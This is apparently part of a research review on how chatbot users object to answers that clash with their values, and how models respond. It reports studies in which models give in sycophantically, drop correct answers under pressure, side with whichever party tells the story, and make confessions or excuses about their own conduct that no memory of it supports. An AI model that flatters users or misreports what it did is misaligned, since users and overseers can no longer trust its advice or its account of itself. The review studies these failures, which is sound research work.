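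Even this exchange is quite different from the one about the mother, because the user objected to how the model had behaved towards them, not to a view it had expressed about how people should live. The moral complaint also relied on a confession the model could not truthfully make, since it cannot recall why it produced the links. A search by topic would wrongly flag the Nancy B. conversation as a likely value clash because it is about life and death, but every correction in it concerns what happened in the case.

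Erdal doesn't present the four practices as a complete list, and could not ask the users what they meant. The practices are still worth looking for in value clashes, even when no one is wrong about a fact. A user might test a model by asking what their religion teaches about caring for parents, or ask, "Did you say that because you were trained in America?"

### Disagreement and feedback in larger samples

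In *Making Sense through Disagreement*, Pütz (2026) searches more widely, for any case in which users question or disagree with a model's answer. Pütz searches WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M with a public tool that *WildVis* (2024) describes, and compares the cases with research on disagreement between people. Pütz argues that users rely on the same methods with a chatbot as with other people, but that these methods change subtly. The comparison could help test whether users object more openly to a chatbot than to a person. The conference abstract doesn't say how many disagreements Pütz found, and the two million chats it mentions are the whole collection searched.

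Liu and colleagues provide numbers for all kinds of user feedback, including praise, rephrased requests and requests for clarification as well as complaints. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, and later dropped one LMSYS conversation.

| Position of the user's message | LMSYS-Chat-1M: messages with feedback | WildChat: messages with feedback |
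|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

These rates are too high to apply to the collections as a whole. The LMSYS sample included only conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, and they had found none in many others. All 34 sampled WildChat conversations had at least two user messages, but most conversations in WildChat have only one. A few long conversations may also have supplied most of the messages in the last row. The table still supports the narrower conclusion that when people keep talking to a chatbot, most of what they write reacts in some way to its previous answer. The difficulty is finding the few reactions that concern values.

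Liu and colleagues also looked at refusals, one possible source of value clashes. They took samples of 1,000 answers that had drawn negative feedback, positive feedback or neither. Refusals made up about 2.5 per cent of the LMSYS answers and under 1 per cent of the WildChat answers, and neither rate differed meaningfully by type of feedback. Refusals therefore explain little of the negative feedback in these collections, though the figures don't measure how users felt when they met one.

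To choose these samples, Liu and colleagues needed to detect feedback automatically. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini a description of the categories and some examples. Precision and recall measure how well such a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged messages that contain feedback, and recall is the share of feedback messages that the detector flags.

| Test | Precision | Recall |
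|---|---|---|
| Single messages that all contained feedback | 100% | 69% |
| Every message after the first, in whole conversations | 61% | 36% |
| The same whole conversations, with Don-Yehiya and colleagues' earlier instructions | 76% | 27% |

The perfect precision in the first row means little, because every message in that test was feedback and a false alarm was impossible. On whole conversations, which are closer to what a researcher faces, the detector missed nearly two thirds of the feedback. Its precision there, 61 per cent, is also oddly low. Going by the labelled messages in the previous table, a program that flagged everything would have been right 83 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues may have calculated precision over a different set of messages, so the 61 per cent is best treated with caution.

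*WildFeedback* (2024) used another detector, for dissatisfaction only, which had a precision of 83 per cent and a recall of 48 per cent. Human coders also found the task hard, with a kappa of 0.54 between them. Detecting value clashes is harder still, because it requires identifying both that a user is unhappy and why.

### A study of 593 answers

In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025) set out to study values in conversations with a career-advice chatbot that a large European public employment service had built on ChatGPT. The service gave them all 16,908 sessions from February and March 2024. Many users were only testing the chatbot, for instance by asking how to make lasagne, so the researchers filtered the sessions down to 1,863, of which about nine in ten were genuine. From these they chose 187 ethically sensitive sessions, in which users had mentioned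 matters such as illness, disability, migration, money trouble or pregnancy. These sessions contained 593 answers from the chatbot.

Coders checked each answer against nine values and described any harm they saw. They recorded 1,034 problems, kept 585 after discussion, and sorted those into 32 types. Problems with "attentivity", or keeping track of what the user had said, affected about 26 per cent of the answers. Problems with clarity were the rarest, at about 6 per cent.

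Some of the problems could easily offend. The chatbot assumed that a user interested in nursing was a woman, and suggested that an overweight user become a dietician. It recommended teaching to someone who had said they no longer wanted to teach. Other problems, such as wrong telephone numbers and unclear sentences, are ordinary faults. The researchers included them because they treat truthfulness and clarity as values, so their term "value misalignment" covers more than value clashes.

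The researchers decided which answers were problematic, whether or not the user minded. Users' reactions come in only incidentally. When one user wrote, "You're not serious, are you?" and the chatbot failed to pick up the dissatisfaction, the coders recorded a fault in the chatbot's answer, not an objection by the user. They divided the sessions among themselves and settled doubtful cases by discussion, so there is no kappa to show whether other coders would have agreed.

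Motnikar and colleagues kept only sessions with more than one user message and removed every session that the user had restarted. Their sample would therefore exclude someone who was insulted by the first answer and left, or who restarted to get a better one.

None of these studies counts how often users object to an answer's values, and adding their figures together would not produce the missing number.

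### Correcting a count for false hits

To count value objections across a whole collection of chat logs, a researcher would probably train or instruct a detector. Because these objections are likely to be rare, even a good detector would give a misleading count. Suppose that 500 of the 100,000 user messages in a log (0.5 per cent) object to an answer's values, and that the detector finds 60 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other messages. It would flag 1,295 messages, of which only 300 would be value objections.

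| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value objections | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Other messages | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,295 | 98,705 | 100,000 |

Only 300 of the 1,295 flagged messages, or 23 per cent, are real objections. A researcher who reported the raw count would put the rate at 1.3 per cent, more than two and a half times the true rate. The detector makes few mistakes per message, but most of its flags are wrong because messages without an objection are 199 times as common as messages with one.

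The standard correction starts from where flagged messages come from. Some are real objections that the detector caught, and the rest are false alarms.

flagged share = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

= (0.01295 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01) = 0.005

The correction recovers the 0.5 per cent exactly only because both error rates are known exactly. When events are rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can greatly distort the estimate. If the researcher believed the false-positive rate was 0.8 per cent, the formula would give a true rate of 0.84 per cent. If they believed it was 1.2 per cent, the formula would give 0.16 per cent, and at 1.3 per cent it would give a negative number.

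A more reliable approach is to have people read some of the flagged messages. If coders read 300 of the 1,295 at random and found 70 real objections, the researcher would estimate that about 302 of the flagged messages were real objections. Dividing by the recall of 0.60 gives roughly 504 objections in the log. This method doesn't require the false-positive rate, but it still requires the recall, which is difficult to measure. The 200 missed objections are spread among 98,705 unflagged messages, so coders who read 1,000 of these would expect to find two. Researchers could instead test the detector on chats in which users have marked the answers that offended them.

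A detector's precision also depends on how common its target is, so a figure from one setting doesn't carry over to another. The *WildFeedback* detector had a precision of 83 per cent on its test items. The published results imply that about 30 per cent of those items expressed dissatisfaction, and that the detector wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the others. With the same recall and false-positive rate, a detector's precision would be only about 6 per cent if its target appeared in 0.5 per cent of messages.

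Correcting the total also leaves the mix of moves uncorrected. Suppose that 333 of the 500 objections are open and 167 are hints, and that the detector finds 80 per cent of the open ones but only 20 per cent of the hints. It will find about 300 objections, of which 89 per cent are open, compared with 67 per cent of the full 500. If a researcher used these results to compare bluntness towards chatbots with bluntness towards people, the difference would come partly from the detector. Recall therefore needs to be measured separately for each kind of move.

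### From hits to episodes

Coders can seldom classify a flagged message on its own. The following procedure would turn a large log into episodes they could code.

1. Keep the user messages that follow an answer. Remove copies and messages that scripts have sent in bulk, which Zheng and colleagues found in their collection, and limit how many conversations one heavy user can contribute.
2. Run several searches. Besides words like "wrong", look for contrasts such as "in our family" or "where I come from", for words such as "disrespectful", for requests that closely repeat an earlier one, and for repeated apologies. Record which search found each message.
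3. Add a random sample of messages that no search flagged, since silent rephrasings and sarcasm will mostly be there.
4. Extract the conversation around each message, back to the request that led to the disputed answer and forward to at least the user's next message. Objections can come late, and a joke may only become clear afterwards.
5. Where the log allows it, look for other chats from the same connection shortly before or afterwards. The shared address connects the two Nancy B. conversations in this way.
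6. Code the episodes with the six fields, without showing coders which search found them.

Researchers can use the episodes from step 2 to study how people object, because rare and vivid cases are useful for that. To estimate how often people object, they need the random sample or a count corrected for the detector's errors. Combining the step 2 episodes with the random sample without weighting them would make value clashes seem far more common than they are.

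### Moves that text logs miss

Several of the ways users respond to a value clash leave little or no trace in the chat log. Users of AI companions regenerated answers, rewrote them and changed characters' settings, and other users worked around a clash outside the chat. Additional records could capture these moves, but each would expose something users may reasonably consider private.

| Move | What a text log might show | Record that would reveal it | Privacy cost |
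|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerating an answer | Only the version that the user kept | Every version, with times | Keeps material that the user had rejected |
| Editing or deleting an earlier message | The final wording | A history of edits | Keeps disclosures that the user had withdrawn |
| Rewriting the answer in another program | Nothing, or a polite "thanks" | The finished document | May expose letters, health details and other people's names |
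| Changing settings or standing instructions | Better answers with no visible cause | Dated copies of the settings | May state the user's religion, health or sexuality in plain words |
| Switching to another chatbot | A conversation that stops | Linked accounts or browsing history | Builds a profile across companies |
| Letting an offensive answer pass | An ordinary next request | A short question to the user afterwards | Asks people to reveal beliefs they had chosen not to mention |
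| Leaving for good | A conversation that stops | Dates of later visits under a lasting identifier | Makes it easier to trace a person over time |

Existing logs carry some of these risks. Zhao and colleagues automatically removed names, telephone numbers and similar details from WildChat, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that some personal and sensitive information remained, and that WildChat's creators removed more after other researchers alerted them. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers could use hashed addresses and browser details to link one person's conversations. This linking let Erdal see a user abandon one chat and start another. It could also connect a question about a mother's dementia with a later one about the user's debts.

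Hashed addresses don't reliably track people, because a household may share one connection and one person may use many. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* therefore treats its results about individual WildChat users with caution. If an address never appears again, the user may have left in anger, moved house or opened an account elsewhere.

Researchers can learn about some of the missing moves without collecting more text. The employment service's log recorded session restarts, and Motnikar and colleagues could filter by them even though the service collected no demographic details. A log could also record that a user regenerated an answer or changed a setting, without keeping the rejected answer or the setting itself. This would show how often users do these things after answers about family, religion or gender, but not whether they were offended or just wanted a shorter answer.

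To find out why users regenerate an answer or go elsewhere, researchers could ask volunteers who save and annotate their own chats to also note when they do so because of the answer's values. The volunteers could delete anything they don't want to share. A few hundred of these chats could also supply test cases for measuring a detector's recall, which neither public collection can provide.

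## Judging whether the model's reply repaired anything

In the exchange about the mother, the model's second answer gives the user the plan for living together that they asked for. But we can't tell from the log whether the model would stick to that plan if the next question were about the mother's first fall, or whether it would have reversed itself just as readily for a user with the opposite view. An apology would be even weaker evidence of repair, because models often apologise without changing their advice.

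### Apologies and explanations

An early demonstration comes from Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, who asked GPT-3.5 whether 9791 is a prime number. It is.

1. The model answered that 9791 is not prime because 97 × 101 = 9797, which is a different number.
2. Asked "Are you sure?", it apologised and said that 9791 is prime.
3. Asked "Are you now sure?", it apologised again and went back to its first answer, with the same faulty reasoning.

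Anyone who stopped reading after the second answer would have recorded a successful correction. Pütz and Esposito conclude that the model followed the direction the user's questions implied. Their phrase "performance without understanding" means that a chatbot can take part in a repair without grasping what the repair is about. In another test, they wrote that they had dropped a violin on a bottle "and it broke", and the model assumed that the violin had broken. When they replied that "the other thing broke", it apologised for misunderstanding but then described the bottle being dropped instead of the violin.

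The prime-number case comes from a handful of exchanges with one old model, so it is weak evidence about current models. In newer tests, models still reverse their answers, but not every time. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4 to 11 per cent of their answers after "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34 per cent after a user asserted something false.

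Erdal extends the argument from answers to explanations, using "performative accountability" for output that looks like an account of the model's conduct because the user's message called for one. The accusation about fake websites produced a confession, and the complaint about laptop links produced an excuse. In the Nancy B. conversation, the model apologised when the user called an answer incorrect, but not when the user responded to a later error by asking for a new version.

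The model doesn't always accept the explanation a user suggests. When asked whether it had hallucinated an asteroid's number, it replied that this was "not a hallucination but rather an error in the information provided". Neither this denial nor the confession was based on a memory of how the model had produced its answer. So if a user asks, "Did you recommend a care home because you were trained in America?", a "yes" is not evidence about the training.

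Models also often apologise without conceding anything. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) put scripted challenges to 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 58.7 per cent of those kept the original claim. The models kept their claim in 65 per cent of all replies, softened it in 18.4 per cent, dropped it in 15.1 per cent and replaced it in 1.5 per cent.

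Two of the six types of challenge resemble value objections: "You're not qualified to advise on this" and "That advice could cause real harm". Neither mentions the user's own values, so the percentages may not hold for value clashes. On advice tasks, the models referred the user to an outside authority, such as a doctor or lawyer, in 28 per cent of replies. That may be sensible for a medical question, but it leaves a disagreement about family duty unresolved.

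In the study, two human coders agreed almost perfectly on whether a reply contained an apology (a kappa of 0.91), but only moderately on what had happened to the claim (0.54). Apologies are easy to count, so coders may be tempted to use them in place of the harder judgement. The outcome field in the six-field scheme would work better as two columns, one for whether the model apologised and one for whether its advice changed.

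### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

Maths questions make it possible to check whether a revision was an improvement. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models 2,511 solvable questions and 2,600 that lacked the information needed for an answer. They followed each response with three kinds of challenge, each in a separate copy of the conversation:

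- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that [the model's answer] is correct?"
- "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was not the right answer to any of the solvable questions.

A correct response to an unsolvable question was to say that it had no answer. The ranges below cover the three challenges.

| Model | Kept a right answer (solvable) | Corrected a wrong answer (solvable) | Corrected a wrong answer (unsolvable) |
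|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% | 34.0–45.9%, but 13% after "Shouldn't it be 36?" |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% | 45.3–52.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1–92.2% | Up to 62.1% | About 20–30% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept nearly all their right answers, but also most of their wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected most of its wrong answers to solvable questions. But it had answered about 95 per cent of those questions correctly, so after "Are you sure?" it abandoned roughly 1,000 right answers and corrected fewer than 100 wrong ones. Lachenmaier and colleagues also list an overall accuracy of 37 per cent for DeepSeek after the challenges, which is lower than these rates allow, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be combined. Claude's figures for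 correcting answers to solvable questions are less certain than the others, because it had got only about 50 of those questions wrong.

Most of the models were more likely to adopt a suggested answer when the question was unsolvable. When asked "Shouldn't it be 36?", Claude gave 36 as its answer to 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable questions. GPT-4o showed no tendency to adopt the number.

Both abilities also need to be measured in value clashes. A model that rarely changes its answer may have good judgement or may just be stubborn, and the rate of changed answers alone isn't enough to tell which. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test of visual and physical reasoning, two recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, were about equally unlikely to give way to false assertions, but Grok accepted correction substantially more often.

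The percentages don't carry over to value clashes. Lachenmaier and colleagues chose maths because it has unambiguous right answers, and they expect similar patterns elsewhere but haven't tested this. "Are you sure?" also adds no information, whereas "in our family parents live with the children" adds something the model needs, so a plan for living together can be the right response even if nothing was wrong with the first answer. Even unsolvable questions, where no number is correct, differ from value clashes because the right response to them is to decline to answer, which would be little help to someone planning their mother's care.

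### A test with two kinds of objection

A better test uses both objections that should change the answer and objections that should not. Suppose a model revises its answer after 80 of 100 warranted objections and 70 of 100 unwarranted ones. The rates differ by only 10 percentage points, so most of its revisions would have happened whether or not the user had a good reason. A test with only warranted objections would miss this and make the model look responsive.

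| Invented model | Revises after warranted objections | Revises after unwarranted objections | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 10 points |
| B | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 50 points |
| C | 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 10 points |

Model B responds to fewer warranted objections than model A but is much better at telling them apart from unwarranted ones. Models A and C have the same difference between their response rates for warranted and unwarranted objections, although A nearly always gives in and C hardly ever does. Researchers should therefore report both rates as well as the difference.

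With 100 objections of each kind, a difference of 10 points could also be chance. Its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.061

which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −2 to 22 points. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 570 objections of each kind.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, ran a test of this kind on nine models, telling them that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2 per cent of their wrong answers when the claim favoured the right one, and abandoned 31.8 per cent of their right answers when it favoured a wrong one. On moral questions, the corresponding rates were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models do not distinguish moral pressure towards the right answer from moral pressure away from it.

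That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark's labels only 50.3 per cent of the time, which is chance level for two options. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, "helpful" and "misleading" pressure both just claim that the opposite answer is better. The two rates would then be nearly equal even if the model could tell good moral reasons from bad ones. The pressure also contained no moral reasons to assess.

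When Kim and Flanigan told the models to judge independently of other people's opinions, harmful changes on moral questions fell from 37.1 to 16.3 per cent, but beneficial changes fell almost as much, from 36.8 to 17.2 per cent. The models changed their answers less often but were no better at deciding when to change them. In *SWAY* (2026), an explicit instruction against sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users where that isn't warranted) made a Llama model agree with users more and two Claude models disagree with them more.

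### Moral positions under pushback

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) avoided the problem of labels by using 78 moral dilemmas with no agreed solution. They recorded the positions of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a seven-point scale, then gave each model an argument for a position one to six points away from its own.

When the argument was for a position up to two points away, the models' average answers moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way towards it. At four points or more, they moved only 7 to 24 per cent of the way. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception and moved more towards distant positions. The pattern largely disappeared when Wang and Koch repeated the test on factual questions with four of the models. This is a good reason not to use factual tests to predict moral behaviour.

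By this account, a model that slightly favours a care home might come to favour living together after one objection, but would be unlikely to agree that care homes are always wrong. The models in the study weren't simply agreeing with whatever they read. But the study can't show whether they changed their views by the right amount, because the arguments gave reasons that might also have shifted a thoughtful adviser's view a little.

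A model's initial judgment can also be unstable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after small changes in wording but flipped when the story was told from another point of view. Before attributing a reversal to a user's objection, researchers should ask the question again without the objection and see how often the answer changes.

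The model's verdict may also depend on whom it is addressing. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models that judged a person's actions wrong in an independent evaluation often did not state that judgement when replying to the person. Agreement in a chat is therefore weak evidence that the model would give the same verdict elsewhere.

### Support and resistance in real chats

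*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) is a study by Anthropic, which develops Claude, of how Claude responds to values in ordinary use. It started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for some interpretation or judgement. Claude models then classified how Claude had responded to the users' values. The study uses "reframing" for replies in which Claude acknowledges the user's concern but steers towards another way of seeing it.

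| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of the 308,210 conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No values to respond to | 35.7% |

The classifier found values to respond to in 64.3 per cent of conversations. Claude supported those values in about two thirds of these conversations, reframed them in about a tenth and resisted them in about a twelfth. Strong resistance mostly came when users wanted harmful or unethical content. Reframing was especially common in conversations about mental health and relationships.

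These figures don't measure how much of the support was sycophantic. In about 20 per cent of the supportive conversations, Claude expressed the same value as the user. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this was "appropriate responsiveness or problematic sycophancy". Their method didn't record whether the user or Claude expressed a value first, so it can't distinguish a model that changed its position from one that agreed all along. It also gave each conversation a single label for Claude's response, so a chat in which Claude first recommended a care home and then helped plan for living together might count only as support.

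A later Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), classified about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of the conversations where users pushed back and 9 per cent of those where they didn't. Part of this gap may come from how the study defined sycophancy. One of the classifier's criteria was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, which Claude could fail only if a user challenged it.

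### Who decides what is warranted

Disputes about values have no answer key, unlike maths questions, so somebody has to decide which objections should change the answer. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, offer a rule that doesn't require a list of correct moral views. A model should change its position when the user supplies new facts, context or reasoning, but not when the user only insists, shows distress or appeals to status. In their example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A verified message in which the colleague admits this would be a reason to agree, but "I need you to take my side" would not. They score sympathy separately, so a model can acknowledge the team lead's frustration without being marked down for giving in.

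The rule works well for part of the mother's case. "In our family parents live with the children" is new context, which justifies a revised plan. "You're wrong, try again" is only insistence. "That's disrespectful to my mother" is harder to classify. A coder could call it distress, or could call it a new reason because the user has now shown that they think a care home would dishonour their mother.

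A reviewer could judge the model's practical advice separately from its moral verdict. The user's values are a good reason to plan for living together, because the user is deciding how to care for their own mother. They are a much weaker reason for the model to say that people who choose care homes are disrespectful. A model could therefore be right to change the plan but wrong to endorse the general claim, and a single "revised" label would hide the difference. The mother also has a say in where she lives, so a good plan might begin by asking what she wants.

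Huang and colleagues reproduce a real exchange from WildChat that calls for the same distinction. A user insisted that Islam forbids foreign-currency trading, and the chatbot kept replying that scholars disagree and that the user should consult a scholar. A user who follows scholars that forbid it could reasonably ask for advice based on their view. But the chatbot would have misdescribed the debate if it had agreed that the question was settled.

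Developers, users and outside researchers may draw these distinctions differently. According to *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), agreement can be sycophantic without any factual error if it displaces independent judgement. That definition is sensible, but someone still has to decide what independent judgement would have concluded. For a study of family duty, researchers could ask people from several traditions to label each objection before seeing the model's reply. They should then report the results for each group of labellers and keep disputed objections as a separate category, because a majority vote would treat the most common view of family duty as correct.

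Another check, which needs no labels, is to describe the same quarrel to a model from both sides, once as the user who wants their mother at home and once as a sister who wants a care home. The model can reasonably help each of them plan, but it shouldn't tell each that the other is in the wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which a model sided with whoever was telling the story in 45.3 per cent of cases. Training it on moral argument made its verdicts less sensitive to the order of the options, but it still sided with both narrators in 44.0 per cent of cases. A model could also pass such a test without good judgement, for example by always taking the sister's side.

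### Four kinds of change

A user's objection can lead to four outcomes, and each needs its own check. Even a warranted revision may not last beyond the next message.

| What changes | In the mother's case | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence | The model adds "every family is different" but still recommends a care home | Compare the advice before and after, leaving out any apology |
| The course of the chat | Later answers about falls and money also assume that the mother lives at home | Ask a question that depends on the living arrangement without mentioning it |
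| Later chats, through memory or settings | A new chat starts from the family's way of living | Ask the same question in new chats, with the memory or setting on and off |
| The model's weights | People who never objected get different advice | Give the old and new models the same prompts, with no memory or personal settings |

In the Nancy B. conversation, an error came back in the same chat after the user had corrected it. A change that lasts for a whole chat can still be lost when the chat ends. The companion user, for example, found that the same character was offensive again on a new account.

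Memory can make a change in the model's replies last longer than it should. A saved note that the user believes parents should live with their children would help with the next care plan. It could also bias the answer when the user, exhausted after a year of caring for a parent, asks whether a care home might be better. A test of memory therefore needs some questions where the saved value should affect the answer and some where it should not.

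A model's reply in the chat can't show whether its weights will change, because that depends on what the developer does later. Anthropic describes one case in which users' objections did affect the weights. Its researchers identified the ways people pushed back when Claude gave in too easily about relationships, such as criticising its first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. They built artificial conversations from these patterns and had Claude write two responses to each. Another copy of Claude graded the responses against the company's written principles, and Anthropic used the results to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

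Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from these conversations, because it changed other things between the two versions and didn't train a comparison model without the new data. The users' pushback helped change the model, with the aim of making it better at holding its position against similar pushback.

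## What ratings and paired comparisons keep of a user's objection

Before Anthropic could train Claude on users' pushback, its researchers had to work out how people pushed back and build new conversations from what they found. Explicit feedback (a judgement that a user clicks or that somebody asks for) takes much less work to collect, but it keeps much less of what the user wrote.

### One objection in four records

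The exchange about the mother could produce four kinds of record. The user might click thumbs-down on the care-home advice in turn 2, or thumbs-up on the plan for living together in turn 4. The developer might show the opening question to a paid rater, called an annotator, who chooses between the care-home advice and a plan for living together as the reply in turn 2. Or the user might have the whole chat with two models side by side and vote for one at the end.

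| What survives | Thumbs-down on turn 2 | Thumbs-up on turn 4 | Annotator's choice between versions of turn 2 | Vote at the end of the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That someone objected | Yes, as disapproval | Only in the text of turn 3 | No | Only in the text |
| Target | The whole answer | In the text: the care-home advice | Only the difference between the two answers | The vote covers every answer at once |
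| Reason | No | In the text: "in our family" | No, unless the developer asks for one | In the text, but not tied to the vote |
| Who objected | An account, if the company keeps the link | The same | At most the annotator's identity, not the user's | Often just a session number |
| Effort spent | One click | The wording of turn 3 | None of the user's | The number of turns |

Of ratings and paired comparisons, only a thumbs-down expresses disapproval by itself, and a user could also click it because an address was wrong or an answer was long-winded. On Claude's website, clicking either thumb shares the full text of the conversation with Anthropic, so a researcher could look for the reason in the user's reply to the answer. But a training method that takes only a prompt, an answer and a label would not use that reply.

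The thumbs-up comes with turns 1 to 3 as context, so training on it makes a plan for living together more likely after a user has explained how their family lives. It does not directly make the care-home advice in turn 2 less likely, so the next user from a similar family may have to raise the same objection. If the developer applies the rating to the whole conversation, the thumbs-up also counts in favour of that advice.

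The annotator may prefer the plan for living together because it suits their own family, or because it has clearer headings. Nobody has objected in either case, so the record contains no objection.

### What four public datasets record

Datasets differ a good deal in how much they record beyond which answer a user chose. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early collection of choices by crowdworkers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 models, often about contested subjects. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, its public website where visitors compare two unnamed models. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues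 (2025) explain how they built Community Alignment, a Meta dataset that covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

| Dataset | Judgement | Turns | Identity of the rater | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | One of two answers | A choice at every turn | Not separated by rater | None |
| PRISM | A score from 1 to 100 for each answer | 2 or more, 3.4 on average | Pseudonymous ID linked to a detailed profile | One comment on the whole chat |
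| Chatbot Arena (2025 release) | A, B, "tie" or "both bad" | Full conversation, sometimes with several votes | Session number | None among the listed fields |
| Community Alignment | One of four answers | 2 to 4 | Separated by rater | For 44% of comparisons |

In HH-RLHF, workers chose an answer and then continued the conversation from it, so an objection in turn 3 would have become part of the context for the next choice, but not for the choice in turn 2. Workers could also say how strongly they preferred an answer. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, so mild irritation counted as much as deep offence.

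Zhang and colleagues count only 115 raters, and at an early stage roughly 20 people had produced about 80 per cent of the data. In the part of the dataset about harm, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer, so an angry message there may have been written to provoke it rather than to object.

PRISM comes closest to the exchange about the mother. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to hold some conversations about something that represented their values, and suggested family as one subject. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", so they could mark every answer as bad, which a forced choice doesn't allow. After each conversation, they wrote an average of 29 words about what was good, bad or missing. A comment such as "it didn't respect my family" would record why the user objected, though a researcher would have to work out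 which answer it referred to.

On Chatbot Arena, a user who gets two recommendations for care homes can vote "both bad". The site then brings in a new pair of models and gives them the earlier answers as context. If the user explains how their family lives, the new models must respond to an objection to advice they didn't give. About 70 per cent of votes are the first in their session, so most have no earlier vote to link to. The session number links votes within one sitting, whereas an earlier LMSYS release, from 2023, included an anonymised user ID.

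Community Alignment collects reasons for individual choices. One annotator preferred an answer for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace". The reason shows what the annotator valued in the answer, which a choice among four pieces of parenting advice would not show by itself. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, against six in PRISM, which makes it easier to see whether someone's choices follow a pattern.

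### When every option makes the same assumption

None of these formats helps much if every option recommends a care home. To test how often options are this alike, Zhang and colleagues showed 60 everyday prompts to about 15,000 people in the five countries and let them choose between answers written to reflect different values. People's choices varied widely within each country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, whose answers in English leaned almost entirely towards secular values and individual self-expression.

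When the researchers drew four answers from the same model, on average only 15 per cent of the sets contained an answer reflecting traditional values. The share rose to 60 per cent when they asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values".

Fine-tuning on ordinary sets of answers barely shifted models towards a chosen value. Models fine-tuned on the more varied sets beat the original models in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. A language model both chose among the answers and judged the comparisons, so the experiment shows that varied options let a model learn a value, but it doesn't show whether people liked the results.

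### How pooling hides a firm minority

Suppose the options do differ, and answer A recommends a care home while answer B is a plan for living together. Nine in ten raters slightly prefer A, and the other tenth almost always reject it.

| Raters | Share | Probability of choosing A | Log-odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Minority | 10% | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| Everyone, pooled | 100% | 0.545 | 0.18 |

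The pooled probability of choosing A is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.545. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they equal the gap between the two scores. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices would therefore learn a gap of ln(0.545/0.455) ≈ 0.18 in favour of A. The minority's log-odds are about sixteen times as large and favour B.

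Such a reward model could pass a common test of quality, which checks whether the gaps between its scores predict raters' choices. Bai and colleagues found that the gaps in their helpfulness model's scores did this very well. In this example, a perfectly accurate model would predict that raters choose A 54.5 per cent of the time, which is the correct rate for the whole pool but not for either group in it.

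If training then made the model always give answer A, raters would get their preferred answer 54.5 per cent of the time. Giving A to the majority and B to the minority would raise this to 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 63.5 per cent. All of the gain would go to the minority, who would get their preferred answer 95 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

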